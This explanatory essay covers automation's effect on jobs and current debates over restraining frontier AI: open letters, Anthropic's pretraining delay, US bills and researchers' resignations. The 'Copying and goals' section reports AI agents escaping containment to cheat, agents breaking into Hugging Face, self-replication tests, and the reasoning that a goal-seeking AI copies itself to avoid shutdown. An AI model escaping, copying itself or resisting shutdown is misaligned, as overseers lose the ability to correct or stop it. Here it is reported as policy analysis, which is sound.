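Ford wanted the government to tax back the wages that companies no longer paid and distribute the money as income. So that people would still have a reason to make an effort, he wanted to pay more to those who studied or did something useful for their community, an arrangement he called a "virtual job". He also wanted to replace payroll taxes, which penalise companies for employing people. His plan would share out the gains from automation without restricting the technology. Ford (2025), in *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, still considered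 it "inevitable" that cheap machine intelligence would be used to automate jobs.

### Race Against the Machine, 2011

Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine* in October 2011, when American output had recovered from the recession but unemployment was still about 9 percent. They thought computers were improving faster than workers could learn new skills and companies could reorganise.

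Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained why this had become noticeable only recently with a story about the inventor of chess, who asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The amounts stay manageable for the first 32 squares and then become absurdly large. They started counting in 1958, when the US government began to track spending on information technology, and assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, so computing reached the second half of the board in 2006. The starting date is arbitrary, and a later one would delay the result by as many years, but the general point about doubling stands.

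They predicted growing inequality, but not a collapse like the one Ford forecast. Educated workers would gain at the expense of the less educated, a few stars at the expense of everyone else in their field, and owners at the expense of employees. Average income could therefore rise while a typical person's income fell. They recommended better schools, more skilled immigration, support for new businesses, more spending on roads and research, and lower taxes on employment. They also wrote that people should learn to race with machines, as in chess tournaments where a person with a computer could beat the best computer playing alone. The chess example no longer holds, because programs soon became so strong that human help hardly improves them.

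American unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by the end of 2019, and typical workers' pay started to rise again around 2015. Productivity grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the decade before, whereas rapid automation would have made it grow faster. Neither book's warnings had come true ten years after publication. But Ford's deadline for routine jobs is 2029, and the programs that can do many of them arrived only after 2022.

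### Why cheaper goods can create work

Economists usually reply that machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them or spend the money they save on something else. The "Old Weaver" of Manchester made the same argument in 1812.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a day. Each earns $200 a day, wages are the only cost, and the shirts sell for $20. A new machine, which costs little enough to ignore, doubles the number of shirts each worker can make. The table shows what could happen if people's total spending stays the same and every $200 they spend elsewhere pays for one day's work.

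| | Before | Price halves, sales soar | Price halves, sales rise a little | Price stays, owner keeps the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts sold a day | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Jobs making shirts | 100 | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| Spending on shirts | $20,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Owner's profit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Change in jobs elsewhere | | −25 | +25 | +50 |
| **Total jobs** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

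The number of shirt workers depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, but the total is always 100. In the last column, this is true only if the owner spends the profit. People also end up with more shirts or more of other things, so society as a whole is richer.

The economist James Bessen found that as cash machines spread, the number of tellers at the average city bank branch in the United States fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened about 43 percent more of them, which kept about 93 percent of the teller jobs (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). After 2010, customers started banking by phone, and the number of tellers fell by more than a third.

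New kinds of work matter too. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

The example ignores how long the change takes and what happens to individual workers. A 55-year-old shirt maker may never get one of the jobs in other industries, which might be in another city and need different skills. The example also assumes that other industries need as much labour per dollar as shirt making did before the machine.

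### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worked out when this reply holds. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), they treat production as a range of tasks, and either a person or a machine does each one. In the simplest version, firms spend the same share of their money on every task, however cheap it becomes. Then

wage = *s* × *Y*/*L*

where *s* is the share of tasks that people do, *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers.

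Automation lowers *s* because machines take over some tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also raises output per worker, *Y*/*L*, because firms automate to save money. Wages fall when the displacement effect is larger.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over six of them. The share *s* falls from 0.60 to 0.54, so wages fall unless output per worker rises by more than 11 percent (0.60 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.11). If the machines are only 30 percent cheaper than the workers, firms save 30 percent on 6 percent of their costs, so output rises by about 2 percent and wages fall by about 8 percent.

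Mediocre machines can hurt workers more than excellent ones. A self-service checkout replaces a cashier but saves the shop little, so shoppers have hardly any extra money to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

New tasks that people do better than machines have the opposite effect. If six new tasks for people replace six that machines used to do, *s* returns to 0.60, and workers share fully in the higher output. In this version of the model, everyone who wants a job has one and only pay changes. Employment falls if a minimum wage stops pay from falling, or if some people choose not to work for lower pay.

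*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, estimates that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent, a difference of about 10 percent over the 30 years. Nobody can observe tasks directly on this scale, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes from labour's share of income in each industry. That share can also fall for other reasons, such as large companies gaining the power to charge more.

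### Industrial robots, 1990 to 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo had more direct evidence about industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and lift in factories. *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007.

They knew how many robots each industry used but not where the robots were, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had at the start. A town full of car factories, for example, counted as highly exposed. An American industry might also buy robots because it was already in trouble, which would make it seem that the robots had caused its losses. To avoid this, they measured how quickly the same industries in five European countries had adopted robots.

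In an exposed area, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, compared with other areas. Because other areas gained a little from the cheaper goods, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated smaller national reductions of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42 percent in wages. This amounts to about 3.3 lost jobs per robot, or roughly 400,000 jobs for the about 120,000 robots that American firms added.

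The local result is fairly convincing because it held after adjusting for Chinese imports and the decline of routine office work. The national figure is less certain because it depends on assumptions about trade between areas. Even if it is right, 400,000 jobs is a small loss compared with the growth in American employment in those years, which was 27 million. In Germany, which had far more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that factories lost jobs but service businesses added about as many. Robots therefore seriously damaged some towns but did not cause mass unemployment.

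### Young workers since ChatGPT

ChatGPT and similar programs can do office work that factory robots never did. Brynjolfsson, who had written about the race with machines in 2011, has been measuring the programs' effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

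There was no sign of widespread job loss in the sample. Total employment grew by about 6 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

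Companies had mainly hired fewer young people, and had not dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI, rather than use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from experience, so it can replace more of what beginners have to offer.

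The paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues describes a pattern but does not prove that AI caused it. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. The researchers estimate that employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, and that about 13 of those points undid the boom. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation halves the gap that has opened since November 2022, from 18 points to 9. Graduates may be doing badly for other reasons, or AI may be harming them because it can reproduce what colleges teach.

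The payroll sample may also overstate the gap between the most and least exposed fifths. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was about 13 points in the sample but about 2 points in a large government household survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed in response to an earlier version of the paper, which reported a 16 percent decline. One rival explanation is rising US interest rates, which began to climb in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and barely changes when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

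Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state groups over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. But hiring dropped immediately, when few companies could yet have reorganised their work around the program, which suggests that something else also contributed.

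Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 8 October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people also left or lost their contracts, so the decline does not amount to 75,000 fewer jobs. Companies that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other companies. The results are therefore good evidence of a change in hiring but give no sign yet of a fall in total employment.

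AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in office work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés* (2026) points out that the jobs that are easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate. A company may have stopped hiring beginners because they are hard to train remotely. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, says employers sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs.

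Some French evidence supports the economists' usual reply. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that firms employed more people and sold more after they adopted AI, though they employed fewer people where they used it for administration. But a growing firm may be taking customers from its rivals, so the result does not show that employment rises across the economy. In a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that French managers expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

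Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Young Canadians were also having more trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a broader cause. Possible causes include the pandemic, rapid population growth through immigration, and trade tensions with the United States, all mentioned in an earlier Statistics Canada article, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). Such large disturbances could also hide a modest effect of AI, so the hiring study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

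Unlike in Canada, employment of young workers in the US sample grew in the less exposed jobs, so a general slump in youth hiring cannot by itself explain the American gap. AI probably caused part of that gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

### When machines do the new tasks too

Two signers of the 1964 memorandum, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed with its plan for the transition. In a footnote, they predicted that machines would also take the new jobs that opened up. Ford raised the same possibility in 2009, when he wrote that perhaps "the new job just gets automated right away".

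If they are right, the shirt example has a different result. If machines do 80 percent of the work in every industry, old and new, workers receive only $4,000 of the $20,000 that people spend each day, and the machines' owners receive the other $16,000. The $4,000 is enough to pay 20 workers $200 a day, or all 100 workers $40. Prices might fall so far that $40 buys more than $200 did before, but that isn't guaranteed.

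This has not happened to the economy as a whole, but there are early cases. Checking AI-written code is a new task for programmers, and when Sumner moved Bun to Rust in May 2026, he gave much of that checking to other copies of the AI.

People might still have work even if machines could do everything. Customers might prefer a human nurse or musician, and there might be too few machines for every job. But if a company can rent a machine for a dollar an hour that does a new job as well as a person, it has no reason to pay a person more than that. The economists' reply then fails even if everyone can find a job, because the job no longer pays enough to live on.

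## The same arguments in today's disputes over AI

If machines take over both new and old jobs, people may lose power as well as income. Governments and companies consider ordinary people's interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that this need would shrink as AI improved, and called the result "gradual disempowerment". Kaczynski had described a similar gradual loss of power in the passage that alarmed Joy.

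Many arguments in the dispute over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) resemble those in earlier calls for restraint on technology. The resemblances do not prove influence, because two people can notice the same danger independently.

### Ideas with a traceable history

Wiener's influence is the easiest to document. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about a machine's purpose. A Freethink article goes further, saying that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's, but gives no example. It also prints part of the essay that the New York Times rejected in 1949, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

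Drexler's ideas reached the AI debate through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on human extinction, Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on his list of sudden disasters and discussed gray goo separately. He later founded an institute at Oxford where Drexler worked. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its notes cite Bostrom's and Russell's books but not Joy's essay. The letter also relies on precedents from biology, citing human cloning and gain-of-function research as dangerous technologies that society has paused. The institute had drafted a set of AI principles in 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. Joy's proposal resembles today's calls for restraint more closely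 than the biologists' proposal does, but his influence on those calls is harder to show.

### Copying and goals

Joy feared intelligent machines largely because they might copy themselves. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who has the file can copy it. It is much harder for a model to get out of its developer's computers by itself and keep running elsewhere.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. The tests cover getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The institute found that the best models could do many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat. That December, it reported that success on such tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported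 in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves. However, these systems already had access to their own files and to a suitable computer, which removed most of the difficulty.

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, though they were improving. That judgement may already be out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

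An escaped model would still be unlike gray goo, because it couldn't make its own hardware. Suppose each copy needs computers that rent for $400 a day. A copy that earns $300 a day, honestly or not, would stop running when its money ran out. One that earns $800 could pay for itself and another copy, so the number could double every day and pass 1,000 in ten days. Growth would end when the copies ran out of victims, customers or spare computers. A model that stole its computing power would pay no rent, but the computers' owners would have a reason to look for it and could switch the computers off once they found it.

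Most current arguments for AI risk don't start with copying. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, fears that AI agents may soon be smarter than any living person, with "drives and desires" that differ from those of the people overseeing them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Such a system could do great harm without copying itself. In any case, AI companies already run thousands of copies of their models because customers pay for them.

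In these arguments, a machine might copy itself as one way to reach its goal. A system with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches it off, and a copy on another computer would protect against that. The danger is therefore closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to gray goo, since it comes from a machine that pursues the wrong purpose very capably. Limits on self-copying, like those the Foresight Institute recommended for nanotechnology, would also then solve only a small part of the problem.

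### Who can build frontier AI, and who can download it

Joy was wrong about frontier AI when he thought that knowledge alone would soon be enough to build dangerous technologies. Many people know roughly how to train a frontier model, but very few organisations can afford to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million run would rise to about $1.4 billion in three years. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record.

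This makes restraint easier than Joy expected. Advanced chips are a little like uranium, since few companies can make them and governments can restrict their sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks to coordinate with China on safety. The controls are imperfect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that December about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had been unaware of it.

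The cost barrier largely disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done. Other people can then run the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that downloadable models speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power more widely. But he warns that if such a model has dangerous abilities, nobody can keep it from people who want to misuse it.

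Joy's claim therefore becomes truer as a model ages. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese company publishes the weights when it catches up, an ability that cost one company billions of dollars is available a year later to anyone with a few powerful computers. Training also gets cheaper. If the cost of matching a model falls by two-thirds every year, a $1 billion model costs about $12 million to match after four years.

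A downloaded model may be all a criminal needs to attack computers, but someone who wanted to start a plague would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. A model that taught this skill well would remove one of the best objections to Joy's argument about lone killers.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 letter appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers wanted every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) reported that over 1,000 experts signed, including Bengio.

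The letter was more specific than Joy's essay, since any laboratory could tell whether it was training something more powerful than GPT-4. The signers also asked for much less than Joy had. They wanted only a temporary halt and did not object to most AI research. They said the pause should be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

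In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. Signers included Bengio, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

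This resembles the appeal against mirror bacteria, which also made the ban depend on future evidence. But biologists can describe a mirror bacterium exactly, whereas nobody can say where a very good AI model becomes a superintelligent one. A company could pass the limit by training a series of slightly better models, without any single step obviously breaking the rule. The statement also didn't specify who would enforce the ban. It declared what the signers wanted, and someone else would have to turn that into a policy.

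### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive early stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving the company's models to projects such as alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

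Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he does not favour relinquishment. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A mild form has existed for years, since models already write code that other models depend on. In the extreme form, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. In 1949, von Neumann had imagined machines with ever more capable descendants, though he expected each generation to need a new body.

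Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, since the company gives up one dangerous use and keeps the technology. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what these measures would achieve. Its results appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

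| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automatic, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months until AI research is fully automatic, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

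Postponing a training run by six weeks produces only two or three days of delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, then use them to start the postponed run from a better position. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Even a large error would not change the conclusion that postponing one training run achieves little delay while other work continues. The extra time might matter more for how people use it, especially if they make the weights harder to steal.

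Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal work. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. Joy also relied on whistleblowers, but Anthropic now has a better check, because it has begun to work with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and could see whether a large training run was under way.

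Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years, not one or two, to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. They recommend that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. The United States would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

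### The bills before Congress

A law could bind every American developer at once, which neither an open letter nor Anthropic could do. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before the US Congress. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models do to other people.
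- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act grew out of *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, an outline that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published on 19 November 2026. The Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of progress. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other input goes into them, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders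 to halt work almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act changed substantially after July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, but the bill's Republican co-author has not formally joined it. As of early December 2026, none of the three bills had become law.

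The table compares the main proposals with Joy's.

| Proposal | What people would give up | Who would have to comply | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment, 2000 | Research he did not list | Scientists and companies everywhere | Inspectors, on an unprecedented scale |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4, for six months or more | All AI laboratories | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence, until it has scientific and public support | Everyone | Nobody named |
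| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Six weeks or more on one training run | One company | Its own staff, and perhaps its evaluators |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that fail safety standards, and possibly some speed | Developers under US law | Government evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Developers under US law | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government blocks | Developers under US law | Independent organisations |

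The proposals have become much more practical since 2000, largely because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a virus laboratory. Joy's other problem with verification remains, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need to see what the chips are doing. Permanent evaluators inside a company could do that, but they would have no access to a rival company in another country.

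A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems after release. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced it in July 2026 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*. The requirement is a sensible minimum, but it does not answer Wiener's 1960 objection that operators also have to notice in time that something is wrong. A switch at the developer's headquarters also cannot stop downloaded copies.

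### Whether safety researchers should leave

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time, key colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged over the next few days, and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. Wiener published his own refusal in 1947 hoping to influence other scientists, but had far less success.

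A month later, Bengio asked others to follow. He addressed *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. His research helped create modern AI, and he admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thinks safety teams now face a similar temptation. He also thinks their work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to release.

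Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, since employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to make systems safer. Amodei adds another, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place.

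A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to argue that Anthropic should not stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good result is 80 percent if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good result is 70 percent while it competes and 60 percent if it withdraws. But this assumes that the rivals carry on as before. If they felt less pressure and slowed down, the chance of a good result without Anthropic might rise above 70 percent, and then Anthropic should withdraw. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these figures, so the calculation mainly shows that the conclusion depends on how rivals would respond.

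Individual researchers, unlike companies, can stop helping to build AI models and still use their expertise. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the outside evaluator METR for this reason. There are too few such jobs for everyone Bengio hopes to persuade. Those who stay will also become less able to slow their companies by quitting later, because AI models are taking over more of the research. A mass resignation that might have stopped a project in 2023 could soon delay it only briefly.

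Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. This is technological determinism within one workplace. Each may be right that the race would continue without them, but they could still change it if they all acted together.

### Slow institutions as a brake

Other researchers think society will slow AI's effects regardless of progress in the laboratories. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Kapoor and Narayanan made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

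Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall only from 12 years to eight. They want to know whether institutions can test drugs faster without becoming careless, and they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake.

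Brown and Duguid made a similar argument against Joy in 2000, but they also wrongly predicted that machines would long remain poor learners. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this mistake by separating what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it. They do see a limit to its present abilities. AI does very well on problems with answers that are easy to check, but in their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

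Kapoor and colleagues accuse many heads of AI companies of technological determinism. They find the same belief among some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI's improvement as the main way to keep people safe. This is unfair to critics who want time for institutions to adapt, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slower change can provide valuable time.

The bottlenecks they describe protect well against harm that depends on adoption, because a hospital, a court or an employer has to decide to use AI. The modest effects on employment so far fit their view. The bottlenecks offer much less protection against an attack or an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone first having to adopt a product. AI companies can also use new models in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators, so recursive self-improvement may meet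 fewer obstacles than any other use.

Kapoor and colleagues recognise much of this, and study recursive self-improvement partly to get early warning of its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so restrictions on a few companies would not be enough. They want society to become resilient enough to withstand misuse of AI when prevention fails.

### The argument for speed

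Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and cofounder of the web browser company Netscape, rejected restraint altogether in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Kurzweil had made a gentler version of this argument about cancer patients in 2000. Andreessen acknowledges the influence by naming Kurzweil and von Neumann among the "patron saints" of his movement. But he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the ideas he opposes, while Kurzweil took the risk of extinction seriously and wanted to ban some designs.

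Delaying advanced AI could lead to deaths that it would have prevented. As in Max More's dispute with Joy, the question is whether delay would lower the risk of extinction enough to outweigh those deaths. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to lower that risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only people now alive. A reduction of that size is easier to believe in for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent than for someone who thinks it is practically zero. Andreessen's comparison with murder holds only if he is right about the risk, and he mostly treated fear of it as part of a campaign against technology.

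Competition with China is a stronger argument for speed, because it can persuade people who accept that AI is dangerous. In another essay that year, Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Drexler had made the same kind of argument for nanotechnology.

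Whether the race is worth winning depends on whether the winner could control the AI it built. If it could, coming second might be disastrous. Otherwise, winning would endanger the winner as much as anyone, and copying a rival's mistake would add to the danger, as with mirror bacteria. Bengio rejects the argument based on competition with China because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He cites the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic weapons, which Joy had also cited, as a proposed agreement that failed because of a race.

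According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has enough of a lead over China and other ways to hold it back. A six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, leaving less for any later delay. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, no American lead is long enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

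### Protective technology first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this policy differential technological development, and it avoids a choice between stopping development and racing ahead. For biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons as long as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the means to attack.

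Bostrom argued that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, even if every possible technology is eventually developed, so he did not need to assume, as Joy did, that people could give one up permanently. His position concedes a good deal to technological determinism but leaves room for policy. The Foresight Institute had also wanted defences to come first, but it relied on responsible developers to move faster. Bostrom wanted to hold back the dangerous work as well.

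The policy is hard to apply to AI because the same research can be both protective and dangerous. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial race. A more capable model may also be better at both finding flaws in other models, as Amodei hopes, and exploiting them.

Amodei's waiting period is one way to separate the two. A company could use its newest model for safety research during the 60 to 90 days, but not to make the next model more capable. Evaluators would have to decide which projects counted as safety research, and companies would have a reason to stretch the definition.

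Another way is to pay for protective work separately. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and will not deceive people. It has no shareholders pressing for a product, but it has to keep up with companies that have them, because a safe system that is years behind might offer little protection against more capable ones. In October 2026 Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. The following month, Anthropic raised about 400 times as much by selling shares.
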